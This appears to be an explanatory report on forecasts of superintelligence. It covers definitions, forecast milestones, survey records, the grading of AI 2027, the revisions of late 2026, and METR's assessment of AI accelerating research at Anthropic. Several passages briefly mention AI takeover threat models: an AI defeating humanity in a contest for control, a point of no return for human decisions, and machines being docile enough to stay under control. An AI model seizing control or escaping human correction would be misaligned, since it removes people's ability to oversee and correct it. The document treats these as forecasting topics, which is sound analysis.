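# Whether superintelligence will arrive sooner than predicted, and what "all bets are off" would mean

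## What superintelligence means and what a forecast of it dates

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters disagree about when one might arrive, and in 2026 several of them moved their predicted dates much earlier. Some who expect it soon think that it will arrive earlier than forecasters have predicted, and that "all bets are off" once it exists, meaning that nobody will be able to rely on the plans, institutions and habits of prediction that worked before.

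When superintelligence will arrive and whether "all bets are off" afterwards are separate questions. Someone who expects it in 2028 could also expect courts, property and governments to carry on, because the system does what its owners and the law require, while someone who expects it in 2100 could think that no plan made today will survive it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, was closer to the second view. He thought nobody was in a position to know whether human-level machine intelligence was a couple of decades or some centuries away. He still expected the step from there to superintelligence to be pivotal, but left open whether the consequences would be good or bad.

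The two claims can conflict when taken to extremes. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted talk of a technological "singularity" into three schools. "Accelerating change" is the idea that technology advances along smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict arrival dates. "Event horizon", the thesis of the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the idea that nobody can predict a future with smarter-than-human minds in it. "Intelligence explosion" is the idea that minds able to improve minds set off a feedback loop. The three support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends a curve of computing progress to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the future after that arrival is predictable, contrary to the event horizon thesis.

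### Superintelligence, AGI and a chess engine

Bostrom has defined superintelligence in several ways. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* gives an early version, an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people in nearly every field, with social skills and wisdom counted alongside scientific creativity. The 2009 version covers "every significant cognitive domain". A later one, which Bostrom concedes is vague, covers only "many very general cognitive domains". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), who discussed this later version in a lecture, pointed out that some such phrase is needed because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess.

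Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes AGI as a system about as capable as a human across a wide range of domains, while a superintelligence far surpasses human abilities. Because people use "AGI" loosely, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, has mostly replaced it with more precise terms (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). When the group does plot dates for "AGI", it means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is well above the level of an ordinary person.

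The chess program Stockfish is a useful test of these definitions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives its Elo rating as 3700, against a human record of 2882. A 400-point gap corresponds to expected odds of ten to one, so a gap of just over 800 points gives Stockfish odds of roughly a hundred to one against the best human player in history. But Stockfish can only play chess, so it is neither an AGI nor a superintelligence.

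Stockfish also falls short inside chess. In a "fortress", one side has extra pieces but no way to break through, so the game will end in a draw. A beginner can see this, but Stockfish relies on searching many moves ahead and rates the position as winning until its search reaches the point where the rules declare a draw. Yet no human beats it over a match. The essay's author concludes that an AI could have similar gaps, fail the strict definition of superintelligence, and still defeat humanity in a contest for control. If that is right, the second claim in the title could come true before the first.

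The idea that such a machine would produce still better machines is older than any of these definitions. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the term "intelligence explosion" adds a trigger point, and very rapid growth after it, to the prospect of machines overtaking people at one skill after another. Good's definition leaves open whether this cycle of improvement would accelerate, which is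 a mathematical and empirical question.

### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his site The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is not a single dimension. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because each has different abilities. Nobody calls squirrels superhuman, even though a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do.

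The definition still works, because it doesn't need a single scale. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, grades a machine separately in each domain, from subhuman through roughly human to "strongly superhuman", which means better than all humans by a significant margin. A superintelligence is strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, or optimal where no better performance is possible, as in noughts and crosses. Nobody has to decide how much chess counts relative to poetry. The squirrel doesn't qualify, because it beats people in one domain but loses in nearly all the others.

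According to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's book on the subject, he distinguishes superintelligence that comes from speed, from many smaller intellects working together, and from better quality of thought. He expects each to be especially good at different tasks, so his account doesn't rank minds on a single scale either.

Kelly also argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so no single entity will do everything better than people do. The domain-by-domain definition does not answer this argument, which is a prediction about what anyone can build. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016) gives a more specific reason for doubt. Humans can think far more than they can communicate, and human emotional intelligence may be a product of that limit. A computer can send out its results about as fast as it computes them, so it may be unable to reproduce the trait. This is a serious objection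 if emotional intelligence counts as a domain. The phrase "virtually all" allows the definition some exceptions, but how many is a matter of judgement.

### The milestones that forecasters date

Superintelligence is such a high and vague bar that forecasters mostly date events on the way to it. The AI Futures Project has the most detailed set of these events. Its definition of an Automated Coder comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and its definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The point of no return is a different sort of event, and its wording in the table follows *Quickly, There's No Time* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

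| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | On nearly every cognitive task, the AI equals or beats the leading human experts |
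| Superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, the AI is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional |
| Point of no return | For practical purposes, human decisions can no longer change how things turn out |

The first four rows rely on thought experiments that place the AI in the present day, so that the standard doesn't shift as the economy changes. For Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the AI Futures Project imagines giving the system the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and asks whether it could then fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. The Superhuman AI Researcher differs from the Automated Coder in its "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

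The group offers a way to measure "twice as far above" for a related milestone that concerns AI research only. The procedure places the AI on the distribution of human researchers and counts standard deviations from the median. If the top researcher stood three standard deviations above the median, the AI would have to stand six above the top researcher, at nine. No human population contains anyone at nine, so the figure comes from extending the human curve far past the data. The definition is exact, but observers would have trouble telling when a system had met it.

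The point of no return is last in the table but may not happen last, because it depends on who has control. People could lose control to a system that still has gaps in its abilities, or stay in control of one that has none. Mowshowitz expects the loss of control to be gradual, with no single decisive moment, but still finds the term useful. He lists other events that a "timeline" may refer to: AI having an impact on the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, a visible AI takeover, and the death of everyone.

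Two people can therefore give different years and still agree. Suppose one says 2028, meaning an Automated Coder in the middle of that year, and the other says 2030, meaning superintelligence in the spring of that year. In one set of runs by the AI Futures Project, the gap between those two milestones was 1 year or 1.75 years, depending on a single assumption about how fast AI improves at research taste. With the 1.75-year gap, the two forecasts match.

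In practice, forecasts can differ in which event they date, and the event is not always clear. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects forecasts made since 2018 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-founded the AI Futures Project. His median was about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 that November. But the earlier number was for human-level machine intelligence and the later one was for the point of no return, so part of the twenty-year drop may come from the change of event. The AI company Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to start by working out what the phrase meant. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli uses "superintelligence" for what the AI Futures Project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a less demanding milestone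 one row higher in the table.

The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the events are nearly the same. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for full automation of all human occupations. It is hard to see why machines that beat people at every task would need another 69 years before they could fill every job. The gap probably reflects how little the respondents had thought about the question more than any considered view of the years between.

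Forecasters also disagree about when the same milestone will arrive. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

### How to read a forecast

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people argue mainly about its speed. Forecasters can agree on when the Automated Coder will arrive but differ by years on when superintelligence will, because they disagree about takeoff.

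Many forecasts measure progress in effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much computation as before, and better algorithms reach the same ability with a third of the computation, effective compute has risen thirtyfold. This comparison requires a measure of ability, and a capability index is one way to provide it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The AI Futures Project treats the index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. In August 2026 it put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year.

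Kelly's objection is stronger here than it was against the definition. An index can rise while some abilities don't improve, so a forecast based on one is little help in predicting when the weakest domain will pass the human level.

Forecasters also differ in which number they report. The most likely year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Here is an invented forecast in which they differ:

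| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 20% | 30% |
| 2030 | 15% | 45% |
| 2031 | 10% | 55% |
| 2032 | 8% | 63% |
| 2033 | 7% | 70% |
| 2034 to 2040 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2029, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until the middle of 2031. AI forecasts often have this shape, because arrival cannot be earlier than now and could be very late. This forecaster gives a 70% chance that 2029 will end without the milestone, so that outcome would hardly refute the forecast. But with 2028 and 2029 ruled out, half of the remaining probability lies before the spring of 2033, so the median moves nearly two years later, even though the forecaster has learned only that the milestone hasn't been reached yet.

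The title of *AI 2027* gives the year that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered most likely, but their median forecasts were later. In the winter of 2025–26, several newspapers compared that year with a new median and so misstated how much the forecast had changed, as the AI Futures Project complained.

Last, a forecast may be conditional. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. A conditional probability of this kind is higher than the forecaster's overall probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date if nobody deliberately slows down, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that date. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6,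 or 42%. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project had not settled whether it was publishing conditional or overall probabilities. Its supplementary material implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of the authors had been assuming full speed. Its forecasts since then assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a date missed because governments or companies halted development will not count against these forecasts.

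## Sooner than whose prediction? The record of AI forecasts

Whether superintelligence will arrive sooner than predicted depends on which prediction is meant, because the published ones differ by decades. Surveys of AI researchers give some of the latest dates, and the heads of AI companies give some of the earliest. If human-level AI arrived in 2032, it would be fifteen years earlier than the surveyed researchers predicted but later than the company heads predicted.

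### Surveys, forecasting panels and company heads

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 edition, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The main question was when it would be feasible to build "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to disregard whether anyone would adopt the machines.

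The answers depended heavily on the form of the question. Half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which put the 50% point 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two results.

The same survey included a question about something close to superintelligence, AI "vastly better than humans" at all professions. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance of existing two years after high-level machine intelligence and a 60% chance of existing thirty years after. If those figures are right, superintelligence will probably arrive in the second half of the century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field,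 which would make even these dates too early.

Müller and Bostrom's older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), allows a comparison of forecasts over time, as does Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Metaculus's dates for the first "truly general AI" appear in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

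| Forecasters | Year of forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2016 | High-level machine intelligence | 2061 |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
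| Metaculus users | 2021 | "Truly general AI" | 2049 |
| Metaculus users | 2022 | "Truly general AI" | 2037 |
| Metaculus users | 2023 | "Truly general AI" | 2033 |

The date researchers predicted in 2023 was about the same as the one predicted a decade earlier, although different people answered. The forecast by Metaculus users moved by sixteen years in two years.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same panel repeatedly. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute launched the panel in June 2025 and had completed three waves of questions by autumn. Besides experts, the panel includes "superforecasters", most of whom earned the label by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament.

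The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But it had asked the experts what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030, according to the wording given in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The 23% is therefore a predicted share of votes, not the probability of rapid progress. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute later corrected its wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

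Company heads expect AGI much sooner. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it within five years. The deadline for Anthropic's more specific prediction, "powerful AI" by early 2027, has not yet passed. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

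Some of the company heads' shorter-term predictions have already failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026, four of them as misses. Three of the misses came from company heads. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code. The one correct prediction was of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, and five are too few to estimate any forecaster's hit rate.

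In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the institute's panel, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. He found that the company heads were only slightly too optimistic. When they said "six months", six to eighteen months was a good estimate.

### Sixty years of "twenty years away"

Early predictions of human-level machines have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. I. J. Good was more cautious in his 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion, but he too thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent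 machine in the twentieth century.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. The most common prediction was that it was 15 to 25 years away. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions resembled those of non-experts. Predictions whose dates had not yet passed also resembled those that had already failed. If someone predicts "about twenty years" whenever they are asked, we learn nothing about AI from the answer.

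The researchers' date of 2047 was 24 years away when they gave it, which is inside Armstrong and Sotala's window. But if researchers habitually chose dates about that far away, the distance would have stayed constant, and it shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The shortest current forecasts, at one or two years, are well outside the window. They could still be wrong, but not because of the same habit, and the forecasters will know soon enough to learn from the result.

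### Benchmarks and mathematics

Recent errors have mostly been in the opposite direction. Todd made formal forecasts for the panel in August 2025, and was more optimistic than most of its members. The table compares some of these forecasts, and two from other people, with what happened. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The time horizon is a measure from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. It is the length of coding task that an AI completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person.

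| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

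Todd gives two reasons for the misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how quickly low scores could rise. When ability grows exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, and a model that has just doubled its score to 4% may soon double it again. After correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025, Todd made more accurate forecasts.

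The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed over a thousand researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. The institute's panel had been less sceptical, but its experts disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them gave an 81% chance of such a solution by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted that AI would solve such a problem, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy".

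A list of only the events that happened will always make earlier forecasts look too low, because nobody gave those events a 100% chance. A fair count also includes predicted events that did not happen, such as the machine smarter than any human that Musk predicted. Some forecasts of slow change were also right. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

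Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate than those for 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median answers with results on five benchmarks related to AI research, and found them mostly right. The respondents were an unusual group, whom Epoch AI describes, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who expect high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and worry about its consequences. Even this group underestimated the AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, predicting a score of 88% for the end of the year when the actual score was 81%.

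The case that AI keeps beating forecasts is strong for mathematics, benchmarks from late 2025 onwards, and revenue, but weak for effects on the wider economy. Superintelligence, as usually defined, needs more than gains in the first three areas, because most cognitive work has no answer that a computer can check.

### *AI 2027* and its grading

*AI 2027* is the most useful case because it gave numbers and months for a fast scenario, and its authors then graded their own predictions. In the scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, somewhat earlier than the authors' median forecasts.

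For the first grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, worked out a pace for each measurable prediction. A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at roughly 65%. The parts differed widely:

- SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, and it reached 74.5%.
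- OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after leading companies did so in the scenario.
- AI's speed-up of software research was behind, mainly because the authors had come to think that they had overestimated it at the start of 2025.

Some grades depended on what counted as the prediction. Progress on METR's time horizon ran at 0.66 of the predicted pace when measured against the published graph, which contained an error, but at 1.04 when measured against a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, set to the scenario's speed. The method of averaging also mattered. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging over categories, which made their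 own scenario look worse.

The scenario was published in April 2025, about 21 months before the date it gives for the automation of coding. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the automation of coding to the end of 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029. The authors thought these dates were too early, because they expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years. Allowing for that, they estimated that the takeoff would start in mid-2028 and end in mid-2030. The estimate of the pace has since risen, to about 75% in a note added in July 2026 and to 70–90% in an August estimate by Lifland and colleagues.

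*AI 2027* therefore predicted faster progress than has occurred, yet Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts because most others missed by more, in the direction of predicting progress that was too slow. But even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The authors have moved their dates both later and earlier. Kokotajlo moved his later after the scenario came out. *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, in the Irish Examiner, reported this and a similar shift among others. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, attributed the shift to people realising "how jagged AI performance is". The next moves were to earlier dates. The table gives each forecaster's median date for an Automated Coder,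 and the last column gives the range they thought 80% likely in August.

| Forecaster | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

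*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* attributes the April change to both data and judgement. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR had revised its measurements and newer models had continued the fast trend. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering it to a third removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months each, that brings the date forward by about six months, so roughly a third of his revision came from his impression of one model. The August dates assume development at full speed, which may account for part of the last change.

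The two forecasts differ more in their ranges than in their medians. Lifland's median was only 26 months after Kokotajlo's, but he gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would not arrive by October 2070, whereas Kokotajlo gave the same chance that it would not arrive by April 2030.

### The revisions of November 2026

In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Within two weeks, several forecasters had published earlier dates. One of them, the AI Futures Project, now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down.

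*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He said the risk used to be a hypothetical one "at some point in the future" and was now a severe one within 6 to 12 months.

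The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had changed his mind over about three months, and published his reasons a few days before the interview appeared. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. AI's results in mathematics persuaded him, because he thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI does best, in which persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields produce many results. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that transformative events "may well happen within months rather than years", and his *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) cites the Christiano interview as a further reason to think so. By 19 November the defence press was also covering such changes of mind, and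 Croxton (2026) used an admission of this kind as his headline, *'I was seriously wrong'*.

These revisions are not independent. Most followed the same METR report, Häggström was responding partly to Christiano, and Patel had worked on his essay with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Four announcements in the same fortnight are therefore much weaker evidence than four people reaching the same date separately.

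Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%, but the two agreed that 20% is high enough to need a plan. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, and he doubts that AI systems could speed up their own development very much without more computing power. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

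*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) opens with a comment from a reader who uses AI every day in an ordinary job and reported seeing no sign of any of this. Patel replied that current models do lack learning abilities that most jobs need, but that his argument is about AI research.

### Why a forecaster cannot plan to be surprised

Moving a forecast earlier is different from the event arriving earlier than forecast. Suppose a forecaster's median for superintelligence was 2035 in January and 2029 in November. If it arrives in 2029, it will be six years early by the January forecast and on time by the November one, so anyone who says in December that it will come "sooner than predicted" has to say which forecast they mean. Subtracting a few more years from the new date because forecasts keep turning out too late may count the same evidence twice, since the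 forecaster has already made the date earlier.

There is also a rule about one's own forecasts. A probability today should equal the average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its chance. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that next month's evidence will move them to a 35% probability of superintelligence by 2030, and a 30% chance that it will move them to 15%. Their forecast today should be

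0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 15% = 24.5% + 4.5% = 29%.

Forecasters who say 20% today but expect to say 29% on average next month have no reason to delay raising their forecast, because whatever makes them expect the rise is already evidence.

Under this rule, a forecast can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. From 29%, this person has a 70% chance of moving up 6 points and a 30% chance of moving down 14, so the expected change is zero (0.7 × 6 = 0.3 × 14). The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as arrival before 2030, but not to median dates. A forecaster may know that their median will probably move later over the next year, because the milestone probably won't arrive in that time. The smaller chance that it does arrive balances this.

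Someone can therefore coherently think that other people's forecasts are too late, but not that their own are. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* after a decade in AI, described being surprised every few months by the speed of progress, "no matter how often I update my predictions". Repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that each update was too small.

A short run of revisions in one direction proves little, however. If each revision were equally likely to move the date earlier or later, Metaculus's forecast would move earlier twice in a row a quarter of the time. Some forecasts have also moved later. Grace and colleagues found that, between the 2016 survey and those of 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' dates moved later for 15 of the 18 specific tasks that all three surveys covered.

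Mowshowitz applies the same test to the November revisions. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, so forecasters should have expected METR's finding and made a large part of the revision months earlier. That is a fair criticism of anyone who would have predicted the result, but the AI Futures Project would not have. In August, even using its most aggressive model, the project gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's figures. The result surprised them and gave them reason to suspect that the model was wrong.

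## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The argument for early arrival depends on AI already speeding up AI research. Most of November's revisions followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed evidence on the question. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is now the main reason. Outsiders can check some of the evidence that progress is faster, but very little of the evidence that AI is the cause.

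### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Some of the scores were for models Anthropic had not released. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try those models and worked from records and interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the work.

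The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the newer trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year, which would make the older one about 15.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
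|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. But the confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score. The scale also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Suppose a model's score on a hard benchmark rises from 40% to 80%. Its ability has grown a lot if the newly solved tasks are much harder than the ones it could already do, but only a little if they are slightly harder. METR tried several assumptions, which produced most of the spread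 from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR's overall judgement of "about 2" also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team, but not all, agreed with that judgement.

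Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in Anthropic's progress, with its larger Mythos models, and no change in the rate of progress otherwise. The scores of the unreleased internal models rule that out. But dprkay replotted the data by model family and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. Part of the 1.9 could therefore be a one-time gain from moving to a larger model.

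All of these figures describe "well-specified" tasks, meaning tasks that a program or a language model can grade. AI companies value such tasks, but a researcher also has to decide which question to ask next, and no benchmark in the index grades that well. Models also now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which leaves little further improvement to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a follow-up on public models, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

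### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A company can improve its models faster with more computing power, more people, a better training method or more help from AI. METR "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training computation, according to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025.

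The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. So far, AI mostly helps people work faster. METR reported that it cannot yet make large, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

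The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up similarly until late 2025, perhaps only because Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. If agents had caused Anthropic's, nostalgebraist would expect the industry's leading edge to have sped up twice, to four times its original pace, which it has not.

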